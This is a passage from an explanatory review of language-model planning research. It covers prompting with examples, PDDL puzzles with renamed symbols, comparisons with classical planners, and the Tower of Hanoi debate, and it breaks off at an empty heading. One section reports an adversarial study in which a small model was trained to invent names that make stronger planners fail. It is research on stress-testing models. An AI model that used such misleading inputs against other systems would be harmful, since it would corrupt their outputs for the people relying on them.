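On other tasks in the same paper, the examples served mainly as a cue. GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 56% with no examples, 96% when told to think step by step, 99% with worked examples, and 97% with examples whose reasoning was incorrect. When the task was to join the last letters of words, it scored 10% with no examples, 53% when told to think step by step, 51% with correct examples, and 48% with incorrect ones. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently already do these tasks and needed only a prompt to write out the steps.

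A model can imitate the form of an example and still get the answer wrong. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) gave models examples for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' answers resembled the examples in style but often failed to reach 24.

### Learning from examples and model size

If models need examples to succeed, abilities that seem to emerge with size may partly reflect how well larger models learn from a prompt. Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, without examples the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception relied on remembered facts about Hinduism and the other on a sense of grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the reported emergence of reasoning abilities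 depends on learning from examples.

Their conclusion still allows size to matter, because small models may be worse at learning from a prompt. Yao and colleagues found signs of this on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia. PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct examples in the prompt than with any of three simpler kinds of prompt. After training on 3,000 solved questions, both did best with ReAct, and the trained 8-billion model beat the 62-billion model prompted in any of the four ways.

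More recent models need examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common programs for grading mathematical word problems took the last number in an answer as the result, even when the model had put its result in a box, as the prompt asked. Examples raised scores partly because they led models to end with the right number. With the grading corrected, strong models such as Qwen2.5 generally did at least as well without examples. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" usually made little difference.

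After the correction, examples still helped weaker and older models, probably by supplying steps that these models could not reliably produce. They helped Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, for instance, but the newer Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion did best without them. How much examples help therefore depends on a model's training as well as its size.

ALFWorld shows the same change. *PACE* (2026) reports that, without worked examples, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 94.8% of the games and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 91.4%. This is good evidence that current models don't need a solution to copy for simple household tasks. The set-up still matters, because the models chose how many actions to carry out at a time in these runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved only 45.5% when it had to take one at a time. The scores are also poor evidence of constrained planning, because neither model solved more than about 3% of the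 sliding-tile puzzles in the same tests.

Examples in the prompt may even make some reasoning models perform worse. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against using examples with DeepSeek-R1 because they lower its performance on complex tasks.

Training on the game itself can also replace examples. Chen and Chen tested a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned the game through trial and error. It solved 79% of unseen games, while a 7-billion-parameter model without this training solved 19%. A 7-billion-parameter model with the training solved 92%, and still solved 75% when the researchers blanked out every description of what the character could see. However, the model also received a list of allowed commands, which revealed some of the same information, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only if the bowl is there.

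### Instructions that contain the plan

Written rules can supply steps too. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study a model's earlier ALFWorld games and write rules for avoiding its mistakes. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57% of new games without the rules and 79% with them. With its reasoning mode on and no rules, it solved 71%.

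When the task was to "put a cool tomato in microwave", the model without the rules put the tomato in uncooled and then typed "look" twenty times. The rules required it to cool the tomato with the fridge first. With them, this kind of omission fell from 35.9% to 11.5% of the tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling. The rule supplied a missing step, but it also clarified the game's use of "cool", since a person could reasonably take "a cool tomato" to mean one that is already cool.

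A similar gap may explain an odd result for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports that with ReAct it solved 96% of the games about putting one object somewhere, but none that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or examining. The same model solved 95% of the cooling games with another method, so it was capable of solving them.

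Models differ in how well they use such rules. *HarnessX* (2026), which calls ALFWorld the benchmark in its collection that depends most on the prompt, found that a rule helps only models that reliably follow it. Weaker models gained more from changes to the software around them.

*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* compared two ways of prompting a language model to plan tasks for a household robot, using 100 commands such as "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me". One used a single prompt containing the functions, rules and examples for every kind of task. The other used two prompts in sequence, the first to sort the command into one of 28 categories and the second to plan it with instructions for that category only. Using two prompts raised the success rate from 7% to 33% for Qwen2.5 and from 17% to 54% for Cogito, both with 14 billion parameters. Claude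 Sonnet 4.6 improved from 81% to 88%.

The researchers attribute the gains to shorter prompts, in which a model is less likely to overlook a rule. But the second prompt also contained a written plan for the category. For fetching, the plan was to go to the object, find it, grasp it, return and hand it over. The researchers also supplied the correct category instead of having the model choose it. The two smaller models may have gained so much mainly because they could follow a plan they couldn't reliably produce. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of a shorter prompt.

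Claude's 81% with the single prompt is also uncertain. The automatic check looked for malformed output, undefined functions, invented arguments and steps in the wrong order, but many plans that passed it lacked required steps. The researchers say they also reviewed the plans by hand to exclude incomplete ones from the success rate, so it is unclear how many of the 81 successes were complete. If many were incomplete, the chain improved Claude's planning by more than 7 points.

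## Planning puzzles with the names removed

Researchers in automated planning use puzzles with explicit rules instead of household chores. They can change every name in a puzzle without changing its rules, which lets them test whether a model follows the rules or relies on familiar words.

### A three-block example

Researchers usually write these puzzles in PDDL, which divides a task into two parts, the domain and the problem. The domain lists the available actions and the facts that can be true, such as one block being on top of another. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

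The standard example is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle mentioned earlier, in which a hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. This is the PDDL for picking up a block, with ?x standing for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
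               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. And this is the same action with the names from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for testing language models on such puzzles:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (not (province ?x))
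               (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is next to them on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The hand first has to move C out of the way.

| Step | Ordinary names | Renamed | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | C is on the table, and the hand is empty |
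| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A is on B, and the hand is empty |

A search program solves both versions in the same way. At the start, the rules permit only unstacking C or picking up B. The program works out the state that each action would produce, then the states that could follow, and stops when it reaches one in which A is on B. It only checks whether the symbols in a precondition match those in the current state, so it doesn't matter whether a symbol is "holding" or "pain". Practical planners such as Fast Downward save time by estimating how far each state is from the goal, but they calculate these estimates from the rules too.

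Drew McDermott introduced renamed puzzles at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains. Language models have much more of that knowledge. They have read many sentences in which someone picks up an object and then holds it, but none in which attacking an object gives it "pain" and removes "harmony" and "province". In the renamed version, they have to learn the effects of each action from the rules in the prompt.

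If a model's score drops after renaming, the names must have been helping it. But the drop alone doesn't prove that the model can't plan, because the renamed puzzle also requires it to keep track of nine words with new and misleading meanings.

### From GPT-3 to o1

PlanBench's main set has 600 Blocksworld tasks. Each task uses three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 steps. The prompt gives all the rules, and a program called VAL checks whether the plan is valid. The next table shows the percentage of valid plans. The first four rows are from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), which included one solved task in the prompt. The other rows are from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which included none.

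| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | n/a |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 34.2 | 0 | n/a |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 62.6 | 0.8 | n/a |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

Until o1, no model solved even 5% of the renamed tasks without special prompting, however well it did with ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the models' successes probably came from pattern matching, since real reasoning should still work when the names change. They also gave 50 people one task each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Those tasks used the ordinary names, so we don't know how much renaming would have lowered people's scores.

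Some details of the test lowered GPT-4's scores. With no solved task in the prompt, it solved 210 of the 600 tasks when the rules were in English but only 106 when they were in PDDL. An example that tracked the state of the blocks after every action raised its score on the misleading words from 26 tasks to 54 but barely changed its score with ordinary names. Strict marking wasn't the main problem, though. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed to reach the goal under a much more forgiving check, in which Valmeekam and colleagues ignored every precondition and every fact that an action should have made false.

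GPT-4's mistakes also don't fit the idea that small errors accumulate over a long plan. It did not necessarily do better on tasks with shorter solutions, though it would have if it had a fixed chance of getting each step right.

Results improved abruptly with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called its performance "a quantum improvement" but still far from the benchmark's ceiling. In a longer study a month later, they found that o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 harder tasks, which needed at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names. When they added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 easier tasks, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. With random strings, it identified 16, and it also wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

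o1-preview may have scored lower on the random strings partly because those tasks were in PDDL, while the other Blocksworld tasks were in English. Still, its 37.3% on freshly generated names is far above anything earlier models achieved and is hard to explain as recognition of familiar words.

### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who co-authored all these studies, thinks language models retrieve approximate plans rather than work them out. They do this by producing text that resembles the plans in their training data. Such a plan will often contain sensible steps, but nothing in the process ensures that each step is possible at the point where it occurs. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), training a model on solved puzzles doesn't change this, because it only turns planning into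 "memory-based approximate retrieval".

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose having a language model suggest a plan and a separate program check it against the rules. If the plan fails, the program reports the error and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that the program has accepted, so every plan it returns is correct under the stated rules.

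The 2023 study had already tried this with GPT-4 on tasks it had previously failed. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the model solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks and 35 of 50 package-delivery tasks, but only 5 of 50 Blocksworld tasks after renaming. The researchers also gave GPT-4's plans, correct or not, to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft plan until it works. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's drafts, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. With the misleading words, it needed 16.1 steps starting from GPT-4's drafts, so they no longer reduced the search.

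These results support the claim that GPT-4 contributed mainly familiar knowledge. Valmeekam and other colleagues of Kambhampati later revised the more general claim about retrieval, describing o1 as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. They still recommended a checker because o1 could give wrong answers without warning.

A model that gets 98% of its plans right still needs a checker, however it arrives at them, if a mistake would be serious and the wrong 2% look as convincing as the rest. The dispute about whether models can plan is therefore partly about whether "can" means often or always.

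### Language models against competition planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (released in November 2025 and since revised to include more recent models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on much harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's main Blocksworld tasks, and some plans run to more than a thousand steps.

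Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use any tools, such as a planner or a program of its own. VAL checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts.

For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners (LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu) on the same tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. LAMA is a common baseline in planning research, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

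| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with random strings, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best conventional planner. With random strings, it solved only 3 fewer. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were removed, and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer, so names still matter to these models. But even DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 tasks without them. It is no longer true that language models can solve planning puzzles only when the words are familiar.

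Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure because it comes mostly from two domains, as the next table shows. The table also shows whether Gemini's written reasoning identified the original puzzle behind the random strings.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
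| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu leads by 211 to 201. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive plans, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Chance also affects the scores, because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and the random strings probably didn't help.

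The researchers also found that GPT-5 had produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift. If mistakes were independent, a model would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of completing a plan that long without error. Many of the steps must be easy because they repeat, but GPT-5 still had to keep track of where the lift and its passengers were.

### Could the models have seen the puzzles before?

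A planning test is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. PlanBench has been public since 2022, and its misleading words have stayed the same, so a later model's training data could include correct plans that use "attack", "feast" and "succumb". The o1 study therefore added new random strings, and its result for those strings is better evidence than its 52.8% for the misleading words.

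Models may also have seen public competition tasks in training. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 tasks from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. Models did best on tasks with blocks and lifts, and all of them struggled with tasks about a robot bartender and a household tidying robot. Even models without special training for reasoning did well with lifts, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the models had seen this kind of task in training. They could not tell whether such successes came from reasoning or recall.

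A model can't copy a whole solution to a new task, but it may already have learned a method for the domain. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 needed examples that showed the method of first putting every block on the table, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method without being shown it. This is an improvement, since the model has to select a method that applies and carry it out correctly, but using a learned method requires less search than finding one from scratch.

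Random strings don't fully solve the problem either, because Gemini still recognised four of the renamed domains. A puzzle about pushing things around a grid has a recognisable structure whatever the things are called. If recognition explained Gemini's performance, its score should have held up much better in the domains it recognised. But it lost seven tasks in both groups, falling from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Gemini may have used a remembered method in Sokoban or Blocksworld, but it kept nearly all of its performance even in the domains it didn't identify.

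The model may still have seen the unrecognised domains before, because all eight were public and a model's written reasoning may not mention everything that influences its answer. A stronger test would use newly invented rules as well as new names and tasks.

### Any plan or the best plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however roundabout. In Blocksworld, for example, a plan can always start by putting every block on the table, though this may involve many unnecessary moves. Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder. Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether models can do this, and they say conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at it. PlanBench included a version in which the plan had to have the lowest possible cost. GPT-4 solved 33% of those tasks, compared with 34.3% when any valid plan was accepted, but the tasks had so few blocks that plans had little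 room for unnecessary moves.

The conventional planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and solved some of the tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks than for the ordinary ones and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Earlier, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld task and 111 seconds for one with random strings as names, while Fast Downward solved every task of both kinds in an average of 0.12 seconds.

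A conventional planner is therefore usually the better tool for someone who has already written the rules in PDDL. The computing power the models need doesn't settle whether they have the ability, but calling them "rivals" to the planners leaves that difference out. The researchers limited the planners' time and memory and gave the language models far more computing power, so nobody knows how the totals would compare with equal resources.

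### Size or training for reasoning

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so we can't plot these scores against scale to check whether the sharp rise is an example of emergence. The tested versions of these two models date from April and August 2025, only four months apart, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement to its training for problems that require reasoning.

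Other comparisons support this explanation. The largest Llama model in the PlanBench table has almost six times as many parameters as the smaller one. It solved 62.6% of the tasks with ordinary names, compared with 34.2% for the smaller model, but did almost no better on the renamed tasks, solving less than 1% of them. The two models are also different versions, so size may not explain all of the improvement on the ordinary tasks. The first models to score substantially on the renamed tasks were o1-mini and o1-preview, both trained for reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was built on a version of GPT-4o, which had solved none of the renamed tasks when its prompt contained no example.

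Goebel and Zips tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.1% on the 93 tasks without its thinking mode and 63.4% with it, a gain of 5 tasks that could easily be chance. Gemini 2 Flash scored 23.7% and its thinking version scored 35.5%, a gain of 11 tasks. Gemini failed some tasks because it ran out of space for its answer.

The effect of training is clearest when the model stays the same size. After the 2023 team trained GPT-3 on 800 solved Blocksworld tasks, its score rose from 1% to about 20%, above GPT-3.5's score. The team considered this a limited gain, and a model that has learned one kind of puzzle may not do better at others. Still, the gain shows that GPT-3's original 1% was not a fixed limit for a model of its size.

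In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on its own solutions to planning tasks, without answers from a larger model. In each round, the model tried 1,000 tasks in each of three domains, and the researchers trained it on its solutions after using a program to remove the invalid ones. After five rounds, the average number of solved tasks had almost tripled in Blocksworld and Sokoban and had grown fivefold in Rovers.

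The model was tested on the same tasks it trained on, so some of the gain may come from memorising its own earlier successful plans. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trained model also found longer plans than before. In Blocksworld, the original model rarely found plans longer than about 20 steps, while the trained one found many with up to 35, without noticeably longer reasoning.

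Model size may still matter. The smaller o1-mini scored 19.1% on the misleading words, compared with 52.8% for o1-preview, although the two may also differ in training. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) report in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that smaller open models often failed in preliminary tests with any kind of renaming. The evidence so far suggests that scores on renamed puzzles rose mainly because of training for reasoning, and that larger models may benefit more from it.

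How sudden the rise looks depends partly on the test. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, and none of the renamed ones, but many of those tasks need very long plans, and VAL rejects a plan with even one mistake. On PlanBench's shorter puzzles, scores rose more gradually, from 1% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4 and 98% for o1-preview. On the renamed puzzles, which are just as short, scores still jumped sharply between GPT-4o and o1-preview. The most likely explanation for that jump is a change in training rather than the scoring rule.

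### Results that conflict

Some later results look less impressive than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PlanBench, both on their own and as part of an agent system. In the system, a language model translates the task from English into PDDL and a conventional planner solves it. If something goes wrong, the model can have specialised agents repair the PDDL. These agents are further calls to a language model, each with its own instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks each.

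| Model | Depots (moving and stacking crates) | Logistics | Renamed Blocksworld | Renamed logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, alone | 21.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4, with agents and planner | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, alone | 99.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with agents and planner | 99.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had almost nothing to gain from a planner and did as well on the renamed tasks as on the others. GPT-5.4 did badly on its own, which is puzzling because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four sets without help. The models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering, but that is only a guess.

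The scoring could also explain some of the difference. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan matched a reference solution, instead of using a program to run the plan. It may reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on the four sets varied by 6 to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but large enough to make small differences meaningless.

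With the agents, GPT-5.4 scored 90% to 100%. The planner found the plans, so these scores are evidence only that GPT-5.4 could write the tasks down correctly in formal terms. Kambhampati recommends a similar division of labour, and it worked very well for GPT-5.4, which did poorly alone.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. The model solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The tasks had the same solutions throughout, so the names must have caused the overall decline, though with 40 tasks the differences between neighbouring scores could be chance.

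Much of the ability remained. Qwen 2.5, an older model without o1's kind of training, solved 40% of the fully renamed tasks, while the much larger Llama 3.1 had solved less than 1% in PlanBench. Qwen's puzzles were probably easier. Debnath and colleagues chose them from 126 tasks whose shortest solutions had a median of four steps, and in 15 of the 126 the goal was already true at the start. Near-zero scores on renamed tasks may therefore have been partly due to the length of the puzzles.

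Obadinma and Zhu searched for names that would make puzzles hardest for a language model to solve. They trained a small Llama model to invent names for the actions, objects and facts, and rewarded it whenever a stronger model failed to solve the renamed puzzle. A program confirmed that each puzzle still had a solution after renaming. The puzzles came from Blocksworld and a simple task in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door.

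| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Names trained to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, door and key | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| o4-mini, door and key | 93 | 57 | 16 |

These are percentages of successful plans. The choice of words matters, since DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well with random words in the door task but almost always failed with the trained names. The results are for models from 2025 and show how badly names can mislead a model, rather than how well it would perform with typical unfamiliar names.

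In one of the study's set-ups, DeepSeek-R1 translated the puzzle into a mathematical problem and wrote code to solve it, so it didn't have to do the search itself. This worked for 98% of the door tasks with the original names, but for 3% with the trained names. Names don't affect a solver, so the model must have failed to express the puzzle correctly. At least some of the damage from renaming therefore comes from misreading the rules rather than from an inability to search.

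Yet when Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each invented name, it was usually right, and it could then solve most of the translated puzzles. It just didn't reliably use those meanings while planning. This weakens the conclusion that the 2023 team drew from GPT-4's near-zero scores. A model may do worse when the names change and still be able to plan once it has worked out what the words mean, even though, as the team argued, renaming wouldn't affect a reasoner that followed the rules perfectly.

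### From puzzles to everyday commands

A PDDL puzzle supplies much of what a short household command leaves out. The domain lists every action and its effects, and the goal is exact, so the model doesn't have to think of a sponge, know that sponges absorb liquid or decide when a spill counts as clean. It still has to choose actions and put them in an order that works.

Valmeekam and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. They divided planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and combining those actions so that none undoes or blocks another. They thought language models were good at the first and very bad at the second, and that most reported successes, such as plans for weddings and recipes, required little of the second. The early household experiments are open to this criticism because human raters could overlook missing steps. It applies less to the later VirtualHome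 tests, in which a program confirmed that the plan achieved the goal, although those tasks were short.

In the newer puzzle results, the best models can combine actions under strict rules, over hundreds of steps and without familiar names, so the criticism no longer applies to them. But these puzzles list the available actions, so they don't test whether a model can supply the right ones itself. A model that succeeds at ordinary chores can also fail at puzzles, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with sliding tiles.

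A set of trip-planning tasks in La Malfa and colleagues' study shows how a model can fail by misinterpreting the request. The traveller wants to spend a set number of days in each of several cities and can take only direct flights. GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of these tasks alone and 3.3% with the agents and planner, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% alone. The researchers read the answers and found that the reference solutions counted a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city. GPT-5.4 may have done the same. A planner can't correct this kind of mistake, because it will find a valid itinerary for the wrong interpretation of the request.

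## Whether long tasks fail in the plan or in its execution

A model can fail a long task in planning, by choosing the wrong steps or the wrong order, or in execution, by making a mistake as it carries the steps out. A puzzle that requires hundreds of written moves tests both. If a program rejects the answer at move 90, the model may have had the wrong plan or may have lost track of one piece while following the right one.

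### Four puzzles that grow

Researchers at Apple started a public argument about this in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the block-stacking puzzle, and another required red and blue checkers in a line to swap sides. In a third, actors and their agents crossed a river in a small boat, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there too.

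The fourth, the Tower of Hanoi, attracted the most attention. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time to rebuild the stack on another peg and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves,

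M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but hardly changes the plan. A person can solve a puzzle of any size by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Adding disks therefore makes execution much harder and planning only slightly harder.

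Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than they had for smaller puzzles, although they were well under their length limit. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

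All-or-nothing scoring would make even a model that is equally accurate on every move seem to collapse as solutions get longer. The table shows the percent chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Fewest moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93 | 99 |
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
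| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01 | 36 |

A constant error rate doesn't fit the results, though. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that made mistakes at that rate would fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, which need 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve. Individual moves seem to have become harder for the model as the puzzle grew.

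In one version of their experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance didn't improve on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. They see this as a further limitation, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But it also suggests the models didn't fail for lack of a plan. Either they already knew the method, or they couldn't carry it out reliably when they had it.

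### Replies and reruns

The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with a lot of help from the language model Claude Opus. It argues that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Large puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When models could answer with a short program instead of a list of moves, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

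The objection about length holds for the largest puzzles. A puzzle with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, and even at three tokens per move the answer would exceed the limit of about 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But length can't explain failures on puzzles with seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves.

The program is good evidence that the models had a correct plan, because it specifies every move. It is weaker evidence that they worked out the plan themselves, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues cite this as a reason for not allowing programs in their test.

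They also tested whether randomness in how models choose words had caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at eight disks when they turned the randomness off, but the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with it on, so randomness had helped slightly.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Success still fell sharply at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the only cause. The test doesn't isolate planning, though, because the full solution was as long as before and the model now had to work out from each new position which part of the method came next.

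In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They had trouble with four or more disks, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle. This looks more like a failure of planning than of execution, though the setup may have contributed, since each copy had to infer the current position from the other's latest moves.

The river crossing puzzle gave a clearer result. With a boat that holds three people, it has no solution for more than five pairs of actors and agents. Shojaee and colleagues originally included such cases and later removed them, but pointed out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where 11 crossings are enough. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings, but it often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for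 three.

The long version is easy because a simple routine solves it, in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and no actor leaves their agent. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and few of the possible sequences are safe. Five pairs need only about a dozen crossings, but the model has to search for them. Gemini's failures with three seats are therefore much better evidence of a planning problem than a mistake in a thousand-move Tower of Hanoi is.

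### Giving the model the plan

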